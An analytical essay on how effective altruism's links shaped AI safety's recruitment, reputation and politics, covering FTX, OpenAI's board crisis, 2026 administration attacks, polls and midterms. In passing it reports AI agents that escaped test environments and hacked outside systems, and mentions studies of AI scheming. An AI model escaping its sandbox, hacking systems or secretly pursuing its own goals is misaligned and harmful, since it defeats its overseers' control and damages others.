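Recruitment into effective altruism suffered for longer. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum*, engagement with the movement's main programmes started growing again only in 2025, when it beat a growth target of 7.5–10% with no increase in spending. AI safety training programmes seem to have had no such slump, which suggests that the FTX scandal hurt effective altruism but did little harm to AI safety.

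But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, and interest in AI rose so much that AI safety could have grown despite a substantial loss from the scandal. Some students may also have joined an AI safety group because they no longer wanted to join an effective altruism group. The scandal would then have shifted recruits from effective altruism groups to AI safety groups, with little change in the number of people who ended up working on AI.

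The FTX collapse also keeps returning to the news. In November 2026, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported that Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, had caused an uproar by hiring Caroline Ellison for its administrative staff. Ellison ran FTX's sister trading firm and was convicted of fraud. The article, which is about how effective altruists spend their money, could introduce the collapse to readers too young to remember it.

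### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) called this effective altruism's second major crisis in a year and found that three of OpenAI's six directors had deep ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at a Georgetown University think tank that it funded. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures. Adam D'Angelo's connection was much looser. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and had voiced similar concerns about AI. Two months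 earlier, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's first outside investors, publicly blamed Altman's dismissal on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, but the decision may have had little to do with the movement's ideas. The law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Readers may discount a review that OpenAI paid for, but Toner's own later account was also mainly about Altman withholding information from the board.

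People who worried about AI risk lost access at OpenAI. Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Semafor considered Sutskever's views on AI generally sympathetic to the movement. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up the team he had co-led, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team's other leader, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken second place to products, then moved to Anthropic, where he continued to work on safety.

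The directors would probably have failed whatever their philosophy. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. They were also likely to revolt because the board had removed a popular chief executive and wouldn't explain why. Semafor cited an early report that the directors had not thought they needed advice from lawyers or communications professionals.

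Semafor's writer saw this as typical of a movement whose followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Bankman-Fried, too, had surrounded himself with fellow effective altruists and ignored established norms for handling risk. This criticism concerns the quality of the people the movement supplies, which matters as much to AI safety as their number. Members of a close network tend to choose people they already trust, who may lack experience an outsider would have brought. Two failures can't show how common the problem is, though, and other companies' boards have also mishandled the dismissal of a founder.

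As with FTX's grants, AI safety had its influence on OpenAI's board only because of effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, writes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky joined the board as part of that arrangement, and Toner joined in 2021, the year he left. Without effective altruism's money, the board might never have had a member whose main concern was AI risk.

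Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had put millions into the movement's charities and into AI companies, drew a different lesson. He told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile such voluntary arrangements were and that the world should not rely on them. He also noted that traders on a prediction market expected the crisis to be bad for AI risk. That forecast was only days old, but his main point has held up reasonably well. It also supports government regulation of AI companies, which many people in AI safety already wanted.

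### The fellows in Washington

A month before the OpenAI crisis, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was helping to put AI specialists into the US government. It funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Congressional offices have few technical staff, so the offer of a free expert appeals to them. Critics told Politico that the fellows might draw attention away from AI's present harms and toward rules that would suit the largest companies. Open Philanthropy responded that Horizon ran the programme independently.

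Nobody seems to have published the numbers needed to measure the effect of this reporting: how many offices asked for a fellow before and after it, and how many withdrew. Horizon still placed new groups of fellows in 2024 and 2025, but some offices may have quietly declined, and some fellows may have stopped mentioning who paid them.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI 17 days after the article appeared. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Politico later reported that staff at RAND, a research institute that had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the order. This shows how much access the network had in October 2023, but the order must have been nearly finished when the first article came out.

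In spring 2024, the Commerce Department wanted Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, to lead safety work at its new AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported in March that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign because of his ties to effective altruism. The department announced his appointment the next month anyway. Christiano was one of the best-known researchers in the field and had played a major part in developing the main method for training chatbots on human feedback. The department might not have appointed someone with the same ties and a weaker record.

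Outside money is also common in Washington, which may have limited the damage. By December 2023 Politico had found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress through a different programme. The largest loss of access came from Donald Trump's election. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, as his administration had promised to do for its own reasons.

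Politico's method of showing influence by tracing grants and past employers has since become a standard form of attack. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, used it against an open letter of July 2026. In the letter, 1,300 employees of American AI labs asked the government to slow the development of automated AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given organisational support, and Wang set out to link them to effective altruism.

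One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had an account on the EA Forum, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, but the fund shut down well over a year before Hedley joined Longview. The other leader, Steven Adler, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which campaigns for faster technological progress and so is unlikely to attract people who want to slow it.

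These links show that people in a small field know one another, but they are weak evidence that anyone planned the reaction to events that July. A week before the letter, OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face had disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. Employees of AI labs could find that alarming without holding any particular philosophy. Still, because so many of the field's organisers and so much of its money come from one movement, writers will keep finding material for articles like Wang's, and a reader who sees ten connections in a row may not check how strong each one is.

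### The Trump administration's campaign

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He meant that the company was frightening people into passing rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. By September 2026 he was applying the charge to a network of organisations linked to effective altruism. Scribner reports that he called them a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose demands for regulation could handicap the United States.

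The campaign intensified that month because well-known people in the industry had started giving the same warnings. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for slower AI development after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump replied that the fear of an AI takeover was a hoax. The official account of Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The post was part of the administration's wider effort to present effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*).

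Michael also called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) lists the administration's motives as fear of losing ground to China and fear that a slowdown would hurt a stock market lifted by AI shares. Neither motive depends on effective altruism, but mocking an obscure philosophy is easier than explaining why the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are wrong about their own products.

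The memo that reached the White House a week later was the most detailed attack. Curi and Caputo report that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House wrote it with the president in mind. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried.

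Those comparisons are about global poverty work, animal welfare, longtermism and research on whether AI systems might have feelings, not about whether advanced AI is dangerous. If AI safety had developed separately from effective altruism, it could have avoided at least the charges about foreigners and shrimp. The charge about foreigners is the most surprising, because supporters of broad outreach have always treated malaria nets as the part of the movement that nobody could object to, but an "America First" reader can see spending on children in other countries as a fault.

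The memo also stated that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline". Supporters of broad outreach make much the same claim in favorable terms, and evidence from the field's early years partly supports it.

The movement's membership made it an easy target for the attack. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and notes that they are mostly male, white, young and highly educated. AI safety itself had support in both parties, though the label can make it look partisan. Two days after the July incident was disclosed, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill to require emergency shutdown systems, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, brought forward an amended bill on advanced AI the same day.

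By the time of the memo, Anthropic had little White House access left to lose. Months earlier, some of its staff had asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it because, one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Officials also thought the company employed too many Democrats and former Biden staff, and it had quarrelled badly with the administration that year. Anthropic's efforts to distance itself from effective altruism did not help it gain access. The movement may have been part of what seemed weird, but a company led by liberal Californians who criticised the president's AI policy would have had trouble getting invited anyway.

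### Public opinion during the attacks

Forlini suggested that the campaign might be backfiring, since public worry about AI seemed to have grown after it began. The evidence was a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But the timing doesn't fit very well. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the figure on 16 September, two days after the Defense Department's attacks began, so most respondents had probably answered before they could have heard of the attacks.

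Two later polls are more useful.

| Poll | Published in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | By 16 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September | 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival; 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | 64% say AI is developing too fast; about 80% want it kept under human control |

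The second row comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the third from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Being "concerned" is a weaker statement than seeing a moderate risk, so the polls don't show that worry rose by ten points in two weeks. They do show that large majorities remained worried after two to three weeks of attacks from the president and his officials. If the campaign was meant to make fear of AI look ridiculous, it had not succeeded by October.

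They show nothing about how people felt toward effective altruism. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) cites The Economist for the claim that most people who know the movement's ideas support them. That agrees with Rethink Priorities' 2025 results. But many people must have first heard the movement's name from opponents attacking it. Polling those people would be a much better test of the damage.

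The movement's growth is similarly hard to use as evidence of the attacks' effect. Zachary Robinson cited attendance at the October conference in New York as evidence of recovery, but people usually plan such trips well in advance, and eNCA printed no attendance figure. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* describes renewed growth and a record conference. Both date from 2025, so they show recovery from FTX but can't show how people responded to attacks that came a year later.

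### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that campaign groups favouring AI safety had "won big" while the AI industry's groups had little success. These groups were mostly super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put the AI-focused groups' spending at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the side that wanted stricter rules.

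The industry's main network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive races it had chosen, according to Gage. One was the South Carolina Senate race, AI groups' biggest general-election bet (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network won mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found a similar pattern in the $250 million spent by AI and cryptocurrency groups combined. In races where the money could have made a difference, most of it went to losing candidates.

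The safety side was really two groups of organisations. The one closest to effective altruism was the Public First network, whose non-profit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. It backed candidates in both parties. Gage names nine of them:

| Candidates backed by Public First | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 4 | 0 |
| Republicans | 1 | 4 |

The results look much more like a Democratic landslide than voters' judgment of AI safety. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for eight of the nine candidates. The two sides opposed each other in one Florida district, where Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won, and Public First backed the Republican.

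The other groups on the safety side were populist and got money from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Gage says they see the problem as who controls AI, more than the technology itself. All ten candidates they campaigned against lost, though most were Republicans in a year when the party lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats. Effective altruism deserves little credit for these wins, but they show that people can want strict rules for AI companies for quite different reasons.

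In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, though some may have been concerned about electricity bills or noise rather than extinction. Hashim judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests, but still expected the election result to matter a great deal for AI. A Congress with large Democratic majorities could pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models.

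### Whether the attacks worked

Those who think the association hurt AI safety can point out that the memo was meant for very few people. Any bill from the new Congress still needs Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. If the memo persuaded him that people who warn about AI care more about shrimp than about families, it could seriously harm AI safety even though polls of the public didn't move. Forlini also reports a worry that the attacks could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. Most of the Republicans backed by Public First lost, so fewer of them will be in Congress to hold that agreement together.

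The administration, however, had plenty of other ways to attack. It called the warnings a hoax and argued that regulation would hand the lead to China. It could have attacked Anthropic as a company of rich Democrats without mentioning philosophy. Effective altruism gave it better material for mockery, but was probably not why it opposed regulation. The campaign also gave the movement a lot of publicity. Singer notes that The Economist put effective altruism on its cover in October as "this century's biggest idea".

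When effective altruists defended the movement, they started with global poverty. Singer pointed to the $1.4 billion that GiveWell's donors had directed to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) opens with the same achievement before turning to AI. The poverty work is an achievement the movement can be proud of without relying on any forecast. This defense is likely to work better on readers who already approve of foreign aid than on the memo's intended reader.

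Olvera also followed the path that broad outreach is meant to create. While working as an American diplomat in west Africa, Olvera was bewildered by how little people cared about the global poor, read a book about effective altruism, and flew to California for the movement's 2017 conference. By 2023 Olvera was tracking which countries had rules for AI. But Olvera also complains that a movement which paid for bed nets is now known for saying that AI will kill everyone, a view that many of its members don't hold, including many who work on AI safety. So in 2026 the association was doing some harm to effective altruism's reputation as well as to AI safety's.

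Hostility from the left could matter more from January, when Democrats take over Congress. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified an oligarchy they already wanted. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous, but the donor has money in an AI company and so has a financial interest in saying so. The populists who did well in November have no such interest, and one of their groups, Guardrails Alliance, says it wants to make money from the AI industry "politically toxic". That would include Anthropic's $40 million. A Democrat who wants strict AI rules may therefore prefer to get them without help from Anthropic or effective altruists.

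So far, the attacks of 2026 have done no visible harm to public support for AI safety. Their effects on officials and on recruitment are unknown. The 2,203 people who applied to MATS for the summer of 2026 did so before the Defense Department's post, so the first useful recruitment figures will come from later rounds. Even a large fall in applications would be hard to interpret, because AI was in the news for many other reasons that autumn.

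## Who stayed away, and what critics and field researchers found

Doctoral students who decide against AI safety because of effective altruism don't appear in any programme's application figures, and nobody seems to have surveyed them as a group. The closest evidence comes from a little academic fieldwork, some interviews and a lot of criticism.

Most of the critics are not people AI safety lost. A loss is someone who was willing to work on AI safety but turned away because of its link with effective altruism. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on AI ethics, doesn't fit that description. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) called the movement "overwhelmingly white male" and blamed its ideology for driving the AI research agenda and feeding a race to spread harmful systems. Someone who thinks AI safety research makes AI more dangerous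 would probably not have joined the field even if it had no link with effective altruism. But some students who read Gebru and then skip an AI safety group may be real losses.

### Studying the people who joined

The main academic study of how the field recruits is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They studied how the AI safety community formed and what social, intellectual and organisational habits sustain it. They treat it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own way of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

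Ahmed described the work on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The team began in 2022 by looking at FTX's Future Fund to see who worked on AI safety. Many of these people had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or maths, and some philosophy or physics. They had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and the works of MacAskill and Ord. Ahmed had been meeting such people for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, but they had always been at the edges of academic conversations.

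The paper opens with an imaginary recruit whose path the researchers consider close to a real one. The story, which doesn't mention global poverty, follows a computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology, joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and takes part in online debates. Persuaded by talk of doing the most good, the student decides to work on risks from AI and ends up building language models at a technology company.

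*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on the study's account of close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. These traits give a fairly small group a large influence on policy. They also risk creating a "monoculture", in which members share so many assumptions that they miss the same mistakes. The proposed code would require researchers to publish their materials and document their tests, so that outsiders can check claims that members now take on trust.

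The study doesn't show how often capable outsiders are put off by having to learn the community's jargon and find someone to vouch for them, though it is easy to see how they could be. The researchers started with the beneficiaries of a fund run by effective altruists, so they were bound to find a field full of the movement's ideas. They also chose not to examine neighbouring groups in depth, such as AI ethics researchers, which some of the people who stayed away probably joined.

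Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on alignment. The findings were preliminary as of May 2025, according to a talk notice, Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). These interviewees had also joined the field, so the study can show what they believe and how they work, but not who considered joining but didn't.

### Poverty as the public face

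Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums without taking part, and collected more than 12,000 texts. The 2023 paper analyses 4,836 of them, about a quarter of which came from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a utilitarian forum that has since closed. Gleiberman also used web archives to see how organisations had reworded their pages, and traced where grants went. Gleiberman did not interview members, expecting them to be less candid with a researcher than with one another online.

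Gleiberman argues that the movement had two versions from the start. The public version was about giving to the poor, while the leaders and most committed members cared mainly about AI and existential risk. Both used the same vocabulary:

| Idea | Public version | Version for committed members |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter wherever they live | People matter whenever they live, including the unborn |
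| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials of aid programmes | Estimates of expected value where no trial is possible |
| Openness to unusual causes | Deworming pills may help pupils more than books | Preventing extinction may do more good than ending poverty |
| Who should get donations | The poorest people in the world | Researchers and organisers in the movement |

Someone who accepted the public version could be led to the other version in small steps, because both used the same words. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge". The Centre for Effective Altruism described the process as a funnel, with a large audience entering at the top and a few highly committed people coming out at the bottom.

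The paper has good evidence that influential people wanted poverty to be the movement's public face. In 2011, a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can told a high-school student that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours was right to talk in public about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the public face, because only sending money to Africa was something people would immediately recognise as good. Scott Alexander wrote the same year that supporters of AI charities should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. The people working on poverty and those working on existential risk were also close from the beginning. Toby Ord was working at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped to create its first logo.

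The evidence that poverty was never a real aim is much weaker. The same pseudonymous leader guessed that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were very interested in existential risk. Some of the vagueness also comes from the idea of doing the most good, which favors malaria nets if no one can influence the distant future and work on AI if people can. If poverty outreach was meant to draw people into AI work, it drew few, since fewer than 12% of 2019 EA Survey respondents had switched their top cause from poverty to AI.

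Gleiberman quotes members who disliked the arrangement and others who didn't mind it. One member joined because of GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept the case for prioritising the long-term future, and "never felt duped". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that the leading members cared most about AI, but thought the gap between public and private messages made the movement somewhat like "a conspiracy or a church". Kulveit stayed and went on to lead a summer programme that brings mathematically gifted teenagers toward AI safety. Ozy Brennan, a well-known blogger in the movement, told members in 2017 to stop being clever and name the cause they thought best.

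Gleiberman writes that since 2018 many of those who resisted the emphasis on AI seem to have drifted away while still believing in effective giving. Their departure reduced effective altruism's membership but probably did very little harm to AI safety, because they had heard the case for focusing on AI and rejected it. AI safety would lose more if someone who might have accepted the case stopped listening after feeling tricked. Such a person is unlikely to have posted about it on the movement's forums, where Gleiberman was looking.

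Gleiberman's other complaint is about money. In April 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for £14.9 million to host events. Open Philanthropy provided $22.8 million for the purchase and renovations. Other grants paid for retreats, personal assistants and therapy for members. In November 2026, Jacob Davis similarly wrote in Jacobin that the movement's circle of concern "increasingly ends at other effective altruists". This describes the whole movement poorly, since it still spent about half its money on global health in 2025. It fits AI safety better, because most spending there pays for people's time and many of those people are effective altruists. A student who had admired the movement for its frugality could reasonably find a manor house off-putting.

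### Why academics kept their distance

The clearest testimony about people who stayed away is in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* and concerns university researchers. Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it has little reason to exaggerate the faults of that funder's network.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the site that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". These are two people's impressions, but both work among the researchers they describe. Their comments suggest that some academics were reacting to the community's manner as well as its arguments.

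The community built its own versions of things that universities normally provide:

- **Places to publish.** Many alignment researchers post their findings on LessWrong, where discussion is quick and detailed but sits beside posts about transhumanism and other subjects that embarrass academics. The more selective AI Alignment Forum requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.
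- **Money.** Most non-profits in the field depend on donors with strong ties to effective altruism, and the same donors fund many of the training programmes.
- **Hiring.** Alex Altair, an independent researcher, recently chose people for a new team. He said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet".

Krueger once asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

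This hurt the research as well as recruitment. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, rediscover old methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. Another group of researchers warned that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. Most of the researchers behind the scheming studies belong to one small community that already expects AI to be dangerous, so they may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

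People inside the field have made the same complaint. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, which included a question about the community's biggest mistakes. According to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the 17 experts' main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and "being too insular". Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that the field relied too much on fundraising and private deals, and that outsiders found it hard to tell sincere concern from a pursuit of power because both often led to the same behaviour. The experts had good reason to think well of their own community, so their criticism carries some weight, though they too were guessing at how outsiders felt.

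### The case for a separate community

The usual defence is that academia could have worked on the problem but showed little interest, as Karnofsky found when he began meeting machine-learning researchers. American funding agencies have also shown limited interest in funding alignment research, so a researcher who sought a university post and a government grant to work on AI safety in 2012 might still have had neither in 2020. Transformer acknowledges that effective altruists took up the problem early and that the field "labored almost alone for close to a decade".

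Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post papers online before review, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Universities also can't afford to train the largest models.

Academic computer science is also less independent than the contrast implies. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's introduction, in which Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that a small group of industrialists limits what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. A safety researcher who moved to a university would still have faced the influence of rich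 people.

This defence works well for the early years. If academics were ignoring AI risk before effective altruists became involved, the movement can't have caused the neglect, and its money kept people working on the problem. The defence works less well for the habits that remained after universities became interested. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no trouble finding students. Ahmed says the network's philanthropies have also helped create grant pools of around $20 million at the National Science Foundation, which reach researchers through ordinary academic channels. Academics can therefore join the field without joining the community, so fewer are likely to stay away because of the community.

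Much of what put researchers off also came from the rationalists, who were writing about AI before effective altruism existed. Krueger has written that some established researchers look at claims on LessWrong and conclude that its users are overconfident beginners. Effective altruists' money helped the rationalist community grow, but didn't create its image problem at universities.

### Women and other missing groups

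Effective altruism and AI safety both draw on a narrow part of the population. Effective altruists are mostly white, young and highly educated. Women made up about a third of the effective altruists in AE Studio's surveys and a tenth of the alignment researchers.

In *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better*, published in TIME in February, Alter (2023) reported that seven women connected to the movement had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault within it. Such experiences could drive away people who never objected to the movement's ideas, though seven accounts can't show how common the behaviour is or whether it is worse than in other young, mostly male communities.

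The community's closeness could make the damage worse. In the San Francisco Bay Area, some researchers live with, work with and date people from the same circle. A woman who wants to avoid one man may have to avoid a workplace, a group house and perhaps someone with a say over her next grant. Other women may read about such cases and never apply. Nobody has counted either group, and women who leave quietly may seem to have lost interest.

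The shortage of women is poor evidence of this by itself. Computer science is mostly male too, and AE Studio found its alignment researchers through LessWrong, which may have made the gap look larger. Effective altruism has a larger share of women than alignment research does, so recruiting from the movement could make the field less male. A hostile culture might still stop women in the movement from going into alignment research.

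An article in Transformer cites a 2025 survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Yet a protest by several campaign groups outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The article suggests that women may be scarce in AI safety partly because the field gives low priority to harms that people already feel, such as lost jobs and fake sexual images. If so, the cause is the field's priorities, which might not change if it cut its ties with effective altruism.

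Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, is frustrated that so few people from countries like his have a say in the field. "How do you know how I feel?" he asked. He responded by co-founding a programme that trains people to make videos about AI safety, rather than staying away. John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, had no background in AI when he read an article by Yudkowsky in TIME in 2023. He now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public. His case suggests that a plain warning can reach people a philosophy seminar would not.

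Sherman's case shows why organisations are cautious about outsiders. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Anton Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement, worries that one would replace extinction risk with more popular causes and squander the field's reputation for expertise. But he told Transformer that he saw a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else and had no solution to it.

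### Critics who also fear AI

By autumn 2026, some critics were attacking effective altruism for doing too little to stop AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement's ties to AI companies leave it unable to stop them, and that it is too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine about AI policy.

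The first part of Williams's charge is that leading effective altruists have a conflict of interest because they have invested in Anthropic or work there. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects billions of dollars to flow to the movement once the company goes public. Charities that hope for that money would have a reason not to campaign for rules that could reduce it.

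The other part concerns what effective altruists want. Some critics accuse them of "successionism", the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or even good. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it. Many effective altruists would reject the view Hendrycks describes, but this ethical disagreement could still put off recruits, because someone who wants to protect their family from AI may not want colleagues who are unsure whether humans should survive.

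The worry about conflicts of interest is older than these articles. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests advanced AI models, was one of the 17 experts interviewed in 2023 and 2024. He said people might think "something was going wrong" if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very concerned about climate change.

Effective altruists reply that AI companies need some staff who have thought hard about the consequences, and that if everyone with such concerns refused to work there, the companies would hire people who lack those concerns. They also point out that some members oppose Anthropic, and that early investors' profits can pay for safety work.

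The first reply gives some people a fair reason to take these jobs, but it doesn't rebut the charge that the movement as a whole has lost its independence. A safety researcher at a company can improve its tests, but would find it harder to argue that the company should close. The argument from profits makes the conflict of interest more obvious, because the more the movement gains from Anthropic's success, the more it would lose from a ban. The internal opposition is better evidence of independence, though it would be more convincing if those opponents could raise money from donors with no stake in AI companies.

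It is hard to say how many people these concerns have driven out of AI safety. Torres clearly changed sides. In 2019 a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Torres that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed but came to agree within months, and now describes the movement as a dangerous cult. The colleague was working on existential risk at the time, so a person can detest effective altruism and stay in a neighbouring field.

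In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao describes nearly 20 years of writing a blog that shared many readers with the rationalists. It became known as a destination for people who had "outgrown" rationalism or whose curiosity went beyond it, and who came to be called "postrationalists". Rao still has friends in the rationalist community but calls them "friends with footnotes". He used to find the community mostly harmless and now thinks it has too much influence over AI to ignore. Departures were evidently common enough to need a label, but some postrationalists may never have considered a career in AI safety.

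Campaigners who distrust effective altruism can stay in AI safety without joining the organisations closest to the movement. Those who want to ban superintelligent AI, for example, can join PauseAI or work with Humans First, an advocacy group trying to win support on the political left. Technical researchers have fewer choices, because most of the non-profits rely on the movement's donors, universities have less computing power, and the other main employers are the AI companies.
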